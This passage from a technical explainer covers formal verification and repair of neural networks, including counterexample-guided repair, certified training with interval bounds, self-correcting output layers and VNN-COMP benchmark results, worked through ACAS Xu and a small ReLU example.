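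Retraining then minimises the ordinary loss plus a weighted penalty for each counterexample. Every weight starts at 1 and doubles whenever a round of training fails to remove the counterexample. To see why the doubling helps, suppose that the ordinary loss of the small network is 10 · (b + 1)², which pulls the bias back towards −1, and that the counterexample is (0.9, 0.8):

| Penalty weight | Bias after training | Output at (0.9, 0.8) |
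|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.05 | 0.65 |
| 2 | −1.10 | 0.60 |
| 4 | −1.20 | 0.50 |

The third round removes the counterexample. The network still violates the property wherever x1 + x2 exceeds 1.7, so the search continues. If it next finds the corner (1, 1), the bias has to fall to −1.5, which makes the whole square safe. When the search finds nothing more, SpecRepair calls the verifier ERAN. If ERAN finds a counterexample, repair resumes.

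Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested SpecRepair and other methods on 36 ACAS Xu repair tasks, with a limit of three hours each, and ran ERAN on every result:

| Method | Proven repairs | Median agreement with original network | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 10,841 s |

nRepair leaves the original network in place and sends violating inputs to a modified copy. It repaired one more network than SpecRepair but changed the advisories far more often. DL2 spent about three hours per task and left 33 of the 36 networks violating their properties. This is a harsh test for DL2, which has no built-in check for when a network is safe. On a robustness task with colour photographs, it repaired all 100 cases, against 88 for SpecRepair, though with a lower median accuracy of 61.8 per cent against 69.6.

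The original photograph classifier had an accuracy of 58.6 per cent, lower than either figure. Repair apparently also gave the network some of the ordinary training it had lacked, so these figures don't show how much the repair alone would lower accuracy.

Of SpecRepair's 36 repair tasks on ACAS Xu, 33 concern property 2, and all 28 of its successes are among them. It did not produce a proven repair for the other three tasks: property 7 on N1,9, property 8 on N2,9, and properties 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 together on N2,9. In the original assignment, 34 networks violate property 2, but the property 2 tasks omit one of them, N5,3. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) later used all 34 as repair cases.

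### When the repair loop ends

A loop that removes one counterexample at a time could go on forever, since a region contains infinitely many inputs. Boetius and colleagues studied when such a loop is certain to stop, assuming that each round of training removes all the counterexamples found so far and changes the network no more than necessary, as measured by the ordinary loss or a similar quantity.

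The effect of training on the number of violations depends on which counterexample the verifier returns. An optimal verifier returns the input that violates the property most severely, while an early-exit verifier stops at the first counterexample it finds.

| Model | Input region | Verifier | Is the loop certain to end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression and other linear models | bounded, with flat sides | optimal | yes |
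| Single ReLU neuron, linear classifier | box | optimal | yes |
| Neural network | bounded | optimal | unknown |
| Neural network | unbounded | optimal | no |
| Any of these | any | early-exit | no |

The two positive results also require the property to be a linear condition on the output. In both cases, the violation at some corner of the region is at least as bad as anywhere else in it. A region has finitely many corners, and once training has fixed a corner, the verifier can't return it again. The small network is a single ReLU neuron on a square, so training has only four corners to fix. The optimal verifier returns (1, 1) first, and fixing that corner by lowering the bias to −1.5 completes the repair.

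With an early-exit verifier, the same repair can go on for ever. The network at first violates the property where x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5. Suppose the verifier returns an input with a sum of 1.65, halfway from 1.5 to 1.8, and training lowers the bias just enough to fix it. The verifier then returns an input with a sum halfway from 1.65 to 1.8, and so on. Each input is a real counterexample, but the bias only approaches −1.3, so the network continues to violate the property on inputs with a sum above 1.8, which make up 2 per cent of the square.

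Unbounded regions cause a different problem. Boetius and colleagues give an example with a single weight θ and a single input x, which can be any number. The property is

ReLU(−θ) + ReLU(θ − x) ≥ 1 for every x,

and training prefers weights that make the first term small. If θ is 0, then x = 0 is a counterexample. Training can fix it by raising θ to 1, but then x = 1 is a counterexample, and after raising θ to 2, so is x = 2. The weight and the counterexample chase each other upwards without end. Yet θ = −1 would satisfy the property for every x.

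Typical properties, including those of ACAS Xu, have bounded regions and apply to full networks, and this case remains open. A deep network's worst violation can be anywhere inside the region, and retraining can move it, so the argument about corners no longer works.

Early-exit verifiers caused no apparent problems in experiments. On the ACAS Xu networks and a digit classifier, repair usually took fewer rounds with the optimal verifier, but each search took so much longer that repair with the early-exit verifier was faster in most cases. For the digit classifier, it was faster still to start with a PGD-style attack and call the verifier only when the attack failed.

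For linear models, the corner argument makes the loop unnecessary. Boetius and colleagues repaired linear models that predict where a database stores its records, as some of the networks in NN4Sys do. Each property covers a range of a single input, so they only had to require a correct output at the two ends of the range and solve for the best weights directly. With a permitted error of 100 positions, this satisfied the specification for 72 per cent of the models, compared with 58 per cent for SpecRepair. Solving directly finds a repair whenever one exists, so the other 28 per cent can't be repaired without a different kind of model.

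If the loop ends with a verifier's proof, the finished network satisfies the property on the whole region, barring rounding errors and bugs. If the loop runs out of time first, the network no longer violates the property at the counterexamples found so far, but nobody knows how many others it has.

### Training on whole violating regions

A single counterexample gives little information about the size or shape of the violating region around it. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* describes a training loop that lists violating regions as boxes and then draws many counterexamples from them.

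The network in this case is a certificate for a controller. It assigns a number V(x) to each state x of the controlled system, and V(x) ≤ 0 means that the state is safe and will stay safe. This is true if every state with V(x) ≤ 0 meets the safety limits now and the controller moves the system from there to another state with V ≤ 0 at the next step.

Suppose the state is a single number, the safety limit is |x| ≤ 1 and V(x) = |x| − 0.8. V marks states with |x| ≤ 0.8 as safe, and these are all within the limit. But if the controller multiplies x by 1.2 at each step, a state of 0.7 moves to 0.84, where V is positive, so 0.7 is a counterexample. The violations are all the states with |x| above 0.667 and up to 0.8. Training on samples from this whole set raises V everywhere it is wrong, while training on 0.7 alone might correct V only near that state.

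The loop finds these regions with randomised decision trees, much as RF-ProVe does. It draws states from the resulting boxes, checks each one against the two conditions and trains only on violations. Harmless states in a box therefore waste some samples but are not used for training. If the boxes yield too few violations, the loop also searches near violations it has already found. After a set number of rounds without a violation, it calls a verifier based on mixed-integer linear programming, which uses a variable that is 1 or 0 to represent whether each ReLU is active. The verifier either proves both conditions for the whole state space or returns a counterexample for further training.

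A low number of violations is not enough to make a certificate useful. A network with V above zero everywhere would mark no state as safe and would satisfy both conditions trivially. The paper therefore also reports how much of the truly safe set the certificate covers, using simulations from 100,000 random states. The main comparison is with an existing method that uses PGD to find counterexamples and the same verifier for the final proof:

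| Task | State variables | Coverage with PGD | Time | Coverage with enumeration | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 219 s | 97.4% | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 5,793 s | 94.6% | 1,287 s |
| Model racing car | 4 | – | timed out | 61.6% | 1,729 s |
| Balancing a pole | 4 | 45.9% | 8,326 s | 45.0% | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 7,955 s | 69.9% | 1,732 s |

Enumeration was faster on every task. According to the abstract, the certified regions were also larger on all benchmarks, but coverage on the pole task was slightly lower. The paper's explanation is that boxes fit the curved boundary of the violating region badly. Coverage clearly improved on the robot arm and the racing car, but the differences for the pendulum, the unicycle and the pole are too small to be conclusive with only three runs per task.

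The times for the PGD method are uncertain too. Their standard deviation is 10,340 seconds for the robot arm and 6,569 for the unicycle. Three runs that all stayed within the stated limit of 150 minutes could not vary that much, so the limit may apply to something other than the whole run.

In another comparison, uniform random samples of the state space replaced the boxes, and the rest of the loop stayed the same. On the pendulum, random sampling needed 1,934 rounds on average, compared with 1,563 for enumeration. On the robot arm, enumeration took 2,129 rounds, while random sampling produced no verified certificate within 5,000.

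The proof for a certificate that passes the final check is about a ReLU network that approximates the system's motion, so it applies to the real system only as far as the approximation is accurate. In simulated races, a car had no collisions in five runs when the certificate could override its steering, but collided in all five runs without it. In the runs with the certificate, the car also braked whenever its predicted state left the certified region, so the proof alone doesn't account for the result.

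### Judging a network after training

Violations among the training inputs, violations among fresh random inputs and a verifier's answer can all give different pictures of the same network. Here is the small network at four stages of a repair that started from the counterexample (0.9, 0.8):

| Bias | Training input (0.9, 0.8) | Violation rate on the square | Verifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | violates | 12.5% | sat |
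| −1.2 | satisfies | 4.5% | sat |
| −1.49 | satisfies | 0.005% | sat |
| −1.5 | satisfies | 0% | unsat |

After the first step, the repair looks complete on the training input, but fresh samples would quickly show that it isn't. At a bias of −1.49, 10,000 fresh samples have a 61 per cent chance of containing no violation, so only the verifier reliably shows that one exists. But the verifier gives the same answer in the first three rows, although the violation rate falls by a factor of 2,500, so a project that counts only violated instances would record no progress until the last step.

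The sample used to estimate a network's violation rate has to be independent of its training. Inputs found by projected gradient descent (PGD) can't be used for this estimate, because PGD steers inputs toward violations. If a developer trains ten networks and keeps the one with the fewest violations on a test sample, that network's rate has to be estimated on a new sample, since its low count may be partly due to chance.

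#### Training and testing on the same property

A proof that a network satisfies a property is valid whether or not the network was trained on that property. But training on the property makes the proof weaker evidence about the rest of the network's behaviour. If a network satisfies property 2 without having been trained on it, this is some evidence that it has learned to treat distant aircraft sensibly. The same result may show only that the training worked if the network was trained on property 2.

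Repairing a network to satisfy one property can make it violate another. For example, adding a large enough constant to the weak left score for every input would ensure that COC never has the highest score. A verifier would then prove property 2 at once, but the network would never advise a weak left turn. Where weak left used to be the best advisory, COC might now have the lowest score, which could break property 3 or 4. Repair methods try to prevent such damage by keeping the ordinary loss low, but SpecRepair's final proof covers only the properties in the repair task, which for the 28 successful repairs was property 2 alone. Running the verifier on properties 1, 3 and 4 would show whether the repair had broken any of them.

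Testing on inputs not used in training is a weaker safeguard. Flinkow and colleagues verified robustness around test images that the networks had not trained on. Their results therefore show that robustness carried over to new images, but not whether it carried over to larger changes or other kinds of property.

#### Comparing a repaired network with a faulty one

The usual check for side effects is accuracy on ordinary test data, but the original data for ACAS Xu are unavailable, so Bauer-Marquart and colleagues sampled inputs uniformly and treated the original network's outputs as correct. Their 99.5 per cent figure therefore measures agreement with the original network, which is known to be faulty.

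In practice, this test barely measures the fault. The region of property 2 takes up only about 0.02 per cent of the input range, and the violations are a small part of that region. If the samples cover the full range, the 0.5 per cent of advisories that changed correspond to a volume about 25 times that of the region, so nearly all the changes must lie outside it. Property 2 does not apply there, and without the lookup table nobody can tell whether the changes made the advice better or worse.

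Boetius and colleagues compared their repaired networks with the originals on a grid of more than 24 million points, after removing the points where the original violates the property so that a repaired network isn't penalised for correcting a violation. The comparison therefore leaves out what the repaired network does at those points, where property 2 requires only that COC no longer comes last.

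## Training and design that aim at no violations

Penalties and repair loops work on individual inputs, so a finished network may still have undiscovered violations. Certified training instead lowers a computed bound on the output over a whole region, and once the bound meets the property's limit, the property is proven for that region. Another approach adds a final layer that prevents violations whatever the network's weights are.

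### Training on a bound

Interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2018, uses interval arithmetic to compute part of the training loss. Suppose the small network ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) must output at most 0.5 when both inputs lie between 0.6 and 0.8. Then x1 + x2 − 1 lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so the upper bound on the output is 0.6 and the loss is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

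The bound is a formula in the weights, so training can compute its gradient. With positive weights w1 and w2 and a bias b, the upper bound here is 0.8·w1 + 0.8·w2 + b. Lowering b from −1 to −1.1 reduces the bound to 0.5 and the loss to zero. No output can exceed the bound, so the property then holds for every input in the box, apart from rounding errors.

The bound is exact here because the output rises with both inputs, so the corner (0.8, 0.8) gives 0.6. Interval arithmetic becomes loose when a later layer combines values that depend on the same inputs. Suppose a second layer subtracts the output of one copy of the small network from that of another. The result is always 0, but each copy's output ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, so interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4. If the property requires a result of at most 0.1, the loss is 0.3 and training changes the weights, even though no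 input violates the property. A deep network combines such values in every layer and passes the widened intervals on to the next.

For a classifier, the loss uses the lowest possible score of the right class and the highest possible scores of the others. If the right class scores between 2 and 5 and a wrong class between 1 and 3, training treats the image as misclassified, with scores of 2 and 3. There may be no single altered image that produces both scores. Training on these pessimistic scores favours weights that keep the intervals narrow, which limits what the network can learn and usually lowers its accuracy.

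### Mixing bounds with attacks

An attack such as PGD errs in the opposite direction, because it may miss the worst input and underestimate the worst loss. MTL-IBP, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines the two losses:

loss = (1 − α) · loss at the input found by the attack + α · IBP loss.

The earlier network that computes the larger of two numbers outputs at most 1 on the unit square, but its interval bound there is 2. If the limit is 0.9, an attack that finds the highest output gives a loss of 0.1, while the IBP loss is 1.1. With α = 0.1, the combined loss is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.20. Narrower bounds still reduce the IBP part of the loss, but that part no longer dominates the training.

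The weight on the IBP loss can be very small. Ladner and colleagues describe the two vision transformers in the ViT benchmark, both trained mainly on PGD attacks. One also used an IBP loss with a weight of 0.01. It classifies 62.21 per cent of unaltered images correctly, against 59.78 per cent for the other, but this doesn't show that the IBP loss improved accuracy, because the networks also differ in number of layers, patch size and the size of the perturbations they trained on.

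Training with MTL-IBP rarely brings the IBP loss to zero on every image, so the trained network still needs a verifier, which can use tighter bounds and split the problem.

### Splitting the region during training

Abstraction-refinement-guided training (ART) applies the same idea to properties such as those of ACAS Xu. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) explain in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* that ART adds a "correctness loss" to the ordinary training loss. The correctness loss measures how far the network's computed output range is from satisfying the property, and a value of zero guarantees that the network satisfies it.

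ART also splits the input region into smaller boxes during training. For the network that computes the larger of two numbers, a limit of 1.5 gives a loss of 0.5 on the whole unit square. Splitting the square at x2 = 0.5, as before, removes the loss without changing the weights. With a limit of 0.9, however, the weights would have to change, because the network outputs 1 at some inputs and no amount of splitting could bring the bound below that.

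Training is not guaranteed to bring the correctness loss to zero. Leino and colleagues also point out that the bounds take longer to compute for larger and more complex networks, so the method may be impractical for them.

### A layer that corrects the output

A property can also hold by design. In the small network, a final step could replace the output N(x) with

0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − N(x)),

which equals N(x) or 0.5, whichever is smaller. The output then never exceeds 0.5, whatever the input or the weights. The input (0.9, 0.8) now gives 0.5 instead of 0.7, which makes the network less accurate if 0.7 was the right answer.

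Leino and colleagues built a layer of this kind for properties that compare a network's outputs with one another. Nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties have this form. The exception is property 1, which limits the score of "clear of conflict" (COC) to a fixed number. The layer takes the network's input and output and works as follows:

1. Find the properties whose preconditions the input satisfies. If the output meets all their postconditions, return it unchanged.
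2. Otherwise, write the postconditions as a list of alternatives, each consisting of requirements of the form "A must rank ahead of B".
3. Look for an alternative that is free of contradictions, trying first those that allow the network's own first choice to stay first.
4. Put the outputs in an order that meets the chosen requirements, and reassign the existing scores in that order.

In the earlier violation of property 2, the scores were 30 for COC, 5 for weak left, 22 for weak right, 12 for strong left and 26 for strong right. The lowest score wins, so COC ranks last, but the property requires it to rank ahead of at least one other advisory. Ranking COC ahead of weak left would change the winning advisory, so the layer first tries ranking it ahead of one of the other three. To put COC ahead of strong right, the layer can swap their scores, which gives COC 26 and strong right 30. To put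 COC ahead of weak right, it can move COC up two places, which gives COC 22, weak right 26 and strong right 30. Both corrections satisfy property 2 and keep weak left as the advisory.

Correcting property 2 cannot break property 1, because the correction always lowers the COC score.

#### When properties contradict each other

Some sets of requirements are impossible to meet. If A must rank ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, no order satisfies all three requirements, although any two are compatible. The layer detects such cases by representing each requirement as an arrow and checking whether the arrows form a loop.

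Properties may contradict each other on only a few inputs. In an example from Leino and colleagues, one property requires class 1 to outrank class 0 for inputs up to 0.5, and another requires the opposite for inputs from 0.5 upwards. Both apply at exactly 0.5, so the layer returns no answer there. It must return a corrected output everywhere else, because the definition allows it to abstain only when no output could satisfy all the properties.

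Abstaining would leave an aircraft in flight without an advisory it needs. Leino and colleagues state that the ACAS Xu properties that apply to each network can all be satisfied together at every input, so the layer never has to abstain.

#### What happens to accuracy

The layer keeps the network's first choice whenever the properties allow it. Leino and colleagues prove that if the properties always allow the correct class, the corrected network is right wherever the original was. For some properties, correcting a violation always changes the network's first choice. Property 8, for example, allows only COC or weak left.

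The team compared the layer with ART on ACAS Xu and on a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide:

| Task | Method | Safe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 ACAS Xu networks reported as unsafe | Original | 0 of 36 networks | 100% |
| | ART | 36 of 36 | 94.4% |
| | Self-correcting layer | 36 of 36 | 100% |
| 9 ACAS Xu networks reported as safe | Original | 9 of 9 networks | 100% |
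| | ART | 9 of 9 | 94.3% |
| | Self-correcting layer | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Collision detection | Original | 328 of 500 properties | 99.9% |
| | ART | 481 of 500 | 96.8% |
| | Self-correcting layer | 500 of 500 | 99.9% |

Both methods made all 45 ACAS Xu networks safe, but ART lowered accuracy by nearly 6 percentage points. Accuracy here again means agreement with the original networks, so those networks score 100 per cent by definition.

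The test also barely exercises the self-correcting layer. Of its 5,000 random points per network, only about one should fall in the small region of property 2. Even a violation there wouldn't count against the layer, because correcting it leaves the advisory unchanged. Leino and colleagues confirm that no test point has a violation whose correction would change the advisory.

ART changed about 280 of the 5,000 advisories per network, presumably nearly all of them outside the region of property 2. It changed as many on the nine networks reported safe as on the 36 unsafe ones, so most of the loss of accuracy probably comes from the retraining itself rather than from removing violations. SpecRepair changed far fewer advisories, though on different tasks and test points.

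In collision detection, each of the 500 properties requires the predicted class to stay the same throughout a small box around one input. The layer enforces this by giving every input in the box the class that the network predicts at the centre. Suppose a box runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and the network switches class at 0.55. The layer moves the switch to 0.6, so a small change can now flip the prediction there. All 500 properties hold, but the network is no more robust outside the boxes. If its prediction at the centre is wrong, the layer gives every input in the box that wrong class.

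#### Running time and larger networks

The layer added 0.26 milliseconds per input on ACAS Xu, which made a prediction take up to eight times as long. The extra time depends mainly on the number of classes and hardly at all on the size of the network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, the layer added 0.77 milliseconds for a network with about a million parameters and 0.82 milliseconds for one with about 24 million. Certified training and most verification methods, by contrast, become much slower as networks grow.

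For CIFAR-100, Leino and colleagues used a property based on the dataset's 20 groups of five related classes. The four other classes in the group of the network's first choice must rank second to fifth. The original network violated this property on about 98 per cent of inputs, and the layer removed every violation. The property always allows the first choice to stay first, so the layer changed no predictions and did not lower accuracy.

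The layer doesn't remove the network's tendency to violate a property. The share of inputs on which the layer intervenes is the underlying network's violation rate, which developers could measure by recording the interventions. The layer also has a gradient, so developers could train a network with it in place, but a simple attempt showed no clear advantage over adding it after training.

#### Averaging over uncertain positions

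The ranking below first place matters in ACAS Xu because the system doesn't know the exact positions and speeds of the aircraft. Leino and colleagues explain that it averages the scores over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities, and then chooses the best advisory. A property that holds in every state can still fail for the average, as in this example with two equally likely states:

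| | COC | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 20 | 10 | 21 | 12 | 13 |
| State B | 20 | 10 | 11 | 22 | 13 |
| Average | 20 | 10 | 16 | 17 | 13 |

Property 2 holds in both states, because weak right outscores COC in state A and strong left outscores it in state B. But COC has the highest average score, which property 2 is meant to prevent. To guarantee the property for the averaged scores, the system would have to apply the layer after averaging.

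### Benchmarks from networks trained for verification

Three VNN-COMP benchmarks contain networks whose developers trained them to satisfy the properties or to be easier to verify.

#### cersyve

The cersyve benchmark contains two safety certificates for each of nine control tasks, one from after initial training and one from after fine-tuning. The tasks have two to six state variables. Each certificate must meet the two conditions described earlier, one on the safety limits and one on the controller's next step. The full cersyve software can also use attacks and a verifier during training.

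In the 2026 results, α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 instances and found counterexamples for the other six. This would fit six tasks in which the first certificate fails and the fine-tuned one passes, but the published results identify the instances only by number, so they don't confirm this.

The six violations were easy to find. α,β-CROWN found each in about 0.2 seconds, and SuperSimple, an entry that does not use splitting, also found them all. SuperSimple proved none of the valid certificates, so proving them required more than simple bound propagation.

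#### The CORA benchmark

The CORA benchmark uses three image datasets and one ReLU architecture with seven layers of 250 neurons. For each dataset, the developers trained one network in the ordinary way, one with IBP and one with set-based training. According to Kaulen and colleagues, CORA trains robust networks by passing zonotopes through them. A zonotope is a star set whose only constraint is that each direction's coefficient lies between −1 and 1.

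Zonotopes track some dependencies that intervals lose. Inputs between 0.6 and 0.8 can be written as x1 = 0.7 + 0.1a and x2 = 0.7 + 0.1b, with a and b between −1 and 1. The small network then outputs 0.4 + 0.1a + 0.1b. Subtracting this output from a copy of itself gives exactly 0, where interval arithmetic gave a range from −0.4 to 0.4. Set-based training should therefore penalize fewer violations that don't exist.

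Of the 180 instances in 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 25, found counterexamples for 127 and left 28 undecided. Ladner and colleagues do not break these results down by training method. If the instances are divided evenly among the three methods, ordinary training accounts for at most 60 of the violations. At least 67 would then be among the 120 instances with IBP or set-based training, so more than half of the instances on networks trained for robustness would be violated.

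SuperSimple proved 21 of the 25 instances that α,β-CROWN proved, a much higher proportion than in the whole competition. One would expect this if most of the proofs concern networks trained to have tight bounds. But the benchmark's time limits are also deliberately short, which favours easy proofs for any network.

#### Challenging Certified Training

Konstantin Kaulen's 2026 benchmark uses six convolutional image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN checked local robustness on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, or about 5 per cent.

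The last column of this table is the share of images that are classified correctly but have a counterexample. It equals the share classified correctly minus the proven and undecided shares. A misclassified image is itself a counterexample, so it shouldn't cause a timeout.

| Images and allowed change | Network | Classified correctly | Proven robust | Undecided | Correct but violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
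| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 10.92% |
| | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 10.76% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 20.36% |
| | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 21.82% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 11.04% |
| | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 9.53% |

The competition used ten instances per network, chosen by how long the earlier checks had taken. Three of each ten had timed out in those checks, compared with 5 per cent of all the original checks. The verifiers together proved 27 of the 60 instances, found counterexamples for 12 and left 21 undecided. These proportions depend on how the instances were chosen, so the table above is a better guide to how the networks behave.

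### Fewer violations or easier proofs

The two networks for CIFAR-10 with a change of 2/255 show why a count of proofs can mislead. The wide network has 5.8 percentage points fewer proofs than the standard one, almost the same share of known violations, and more undecided cases. Depending on how many of the undecided cases are robust, the wide network is correct and robust on 60.3 to 74.6 per cent of images, and the standard one on 66.0 to 72.6 per cent. Either network could therefore be the more robust one, and the standard network may have more proofs only because it is easier to verify.

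On the same CIFAR-10 photographs and with the same architecture, training for an allowed change of 8/255 instead of 2/255 lowered accuracy from 83.5 to 57.2 per cent. It also lowered the share of undecided images from 6.6 to 1.3 per cent, possibly because training for larger changes favours tight bounds more strongly. The shares of violated images can't be compared across the two settings, because a larger region gives more room for counterexamples.

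A classifier that gives every image the same class is perfectly robust, just as a certificate that marks no state as safe meets its conditions trivially. Results for certified training therefore have to include accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Enforcing a property that doesn't suit a network can also make the network's behaviour worse. A self-correcting layer could remove the violations of properties 3, 4 and 7 on the ACAS Xu network N1,9. But in the region of property 3, that property forbids COC and property 7 forbids both strong turns, so the layer would always advise a weak turn. The aircraft would then turn because of an intruder that will pass in less than a second, even though the two will stay vertically separated for another 100 seconds.
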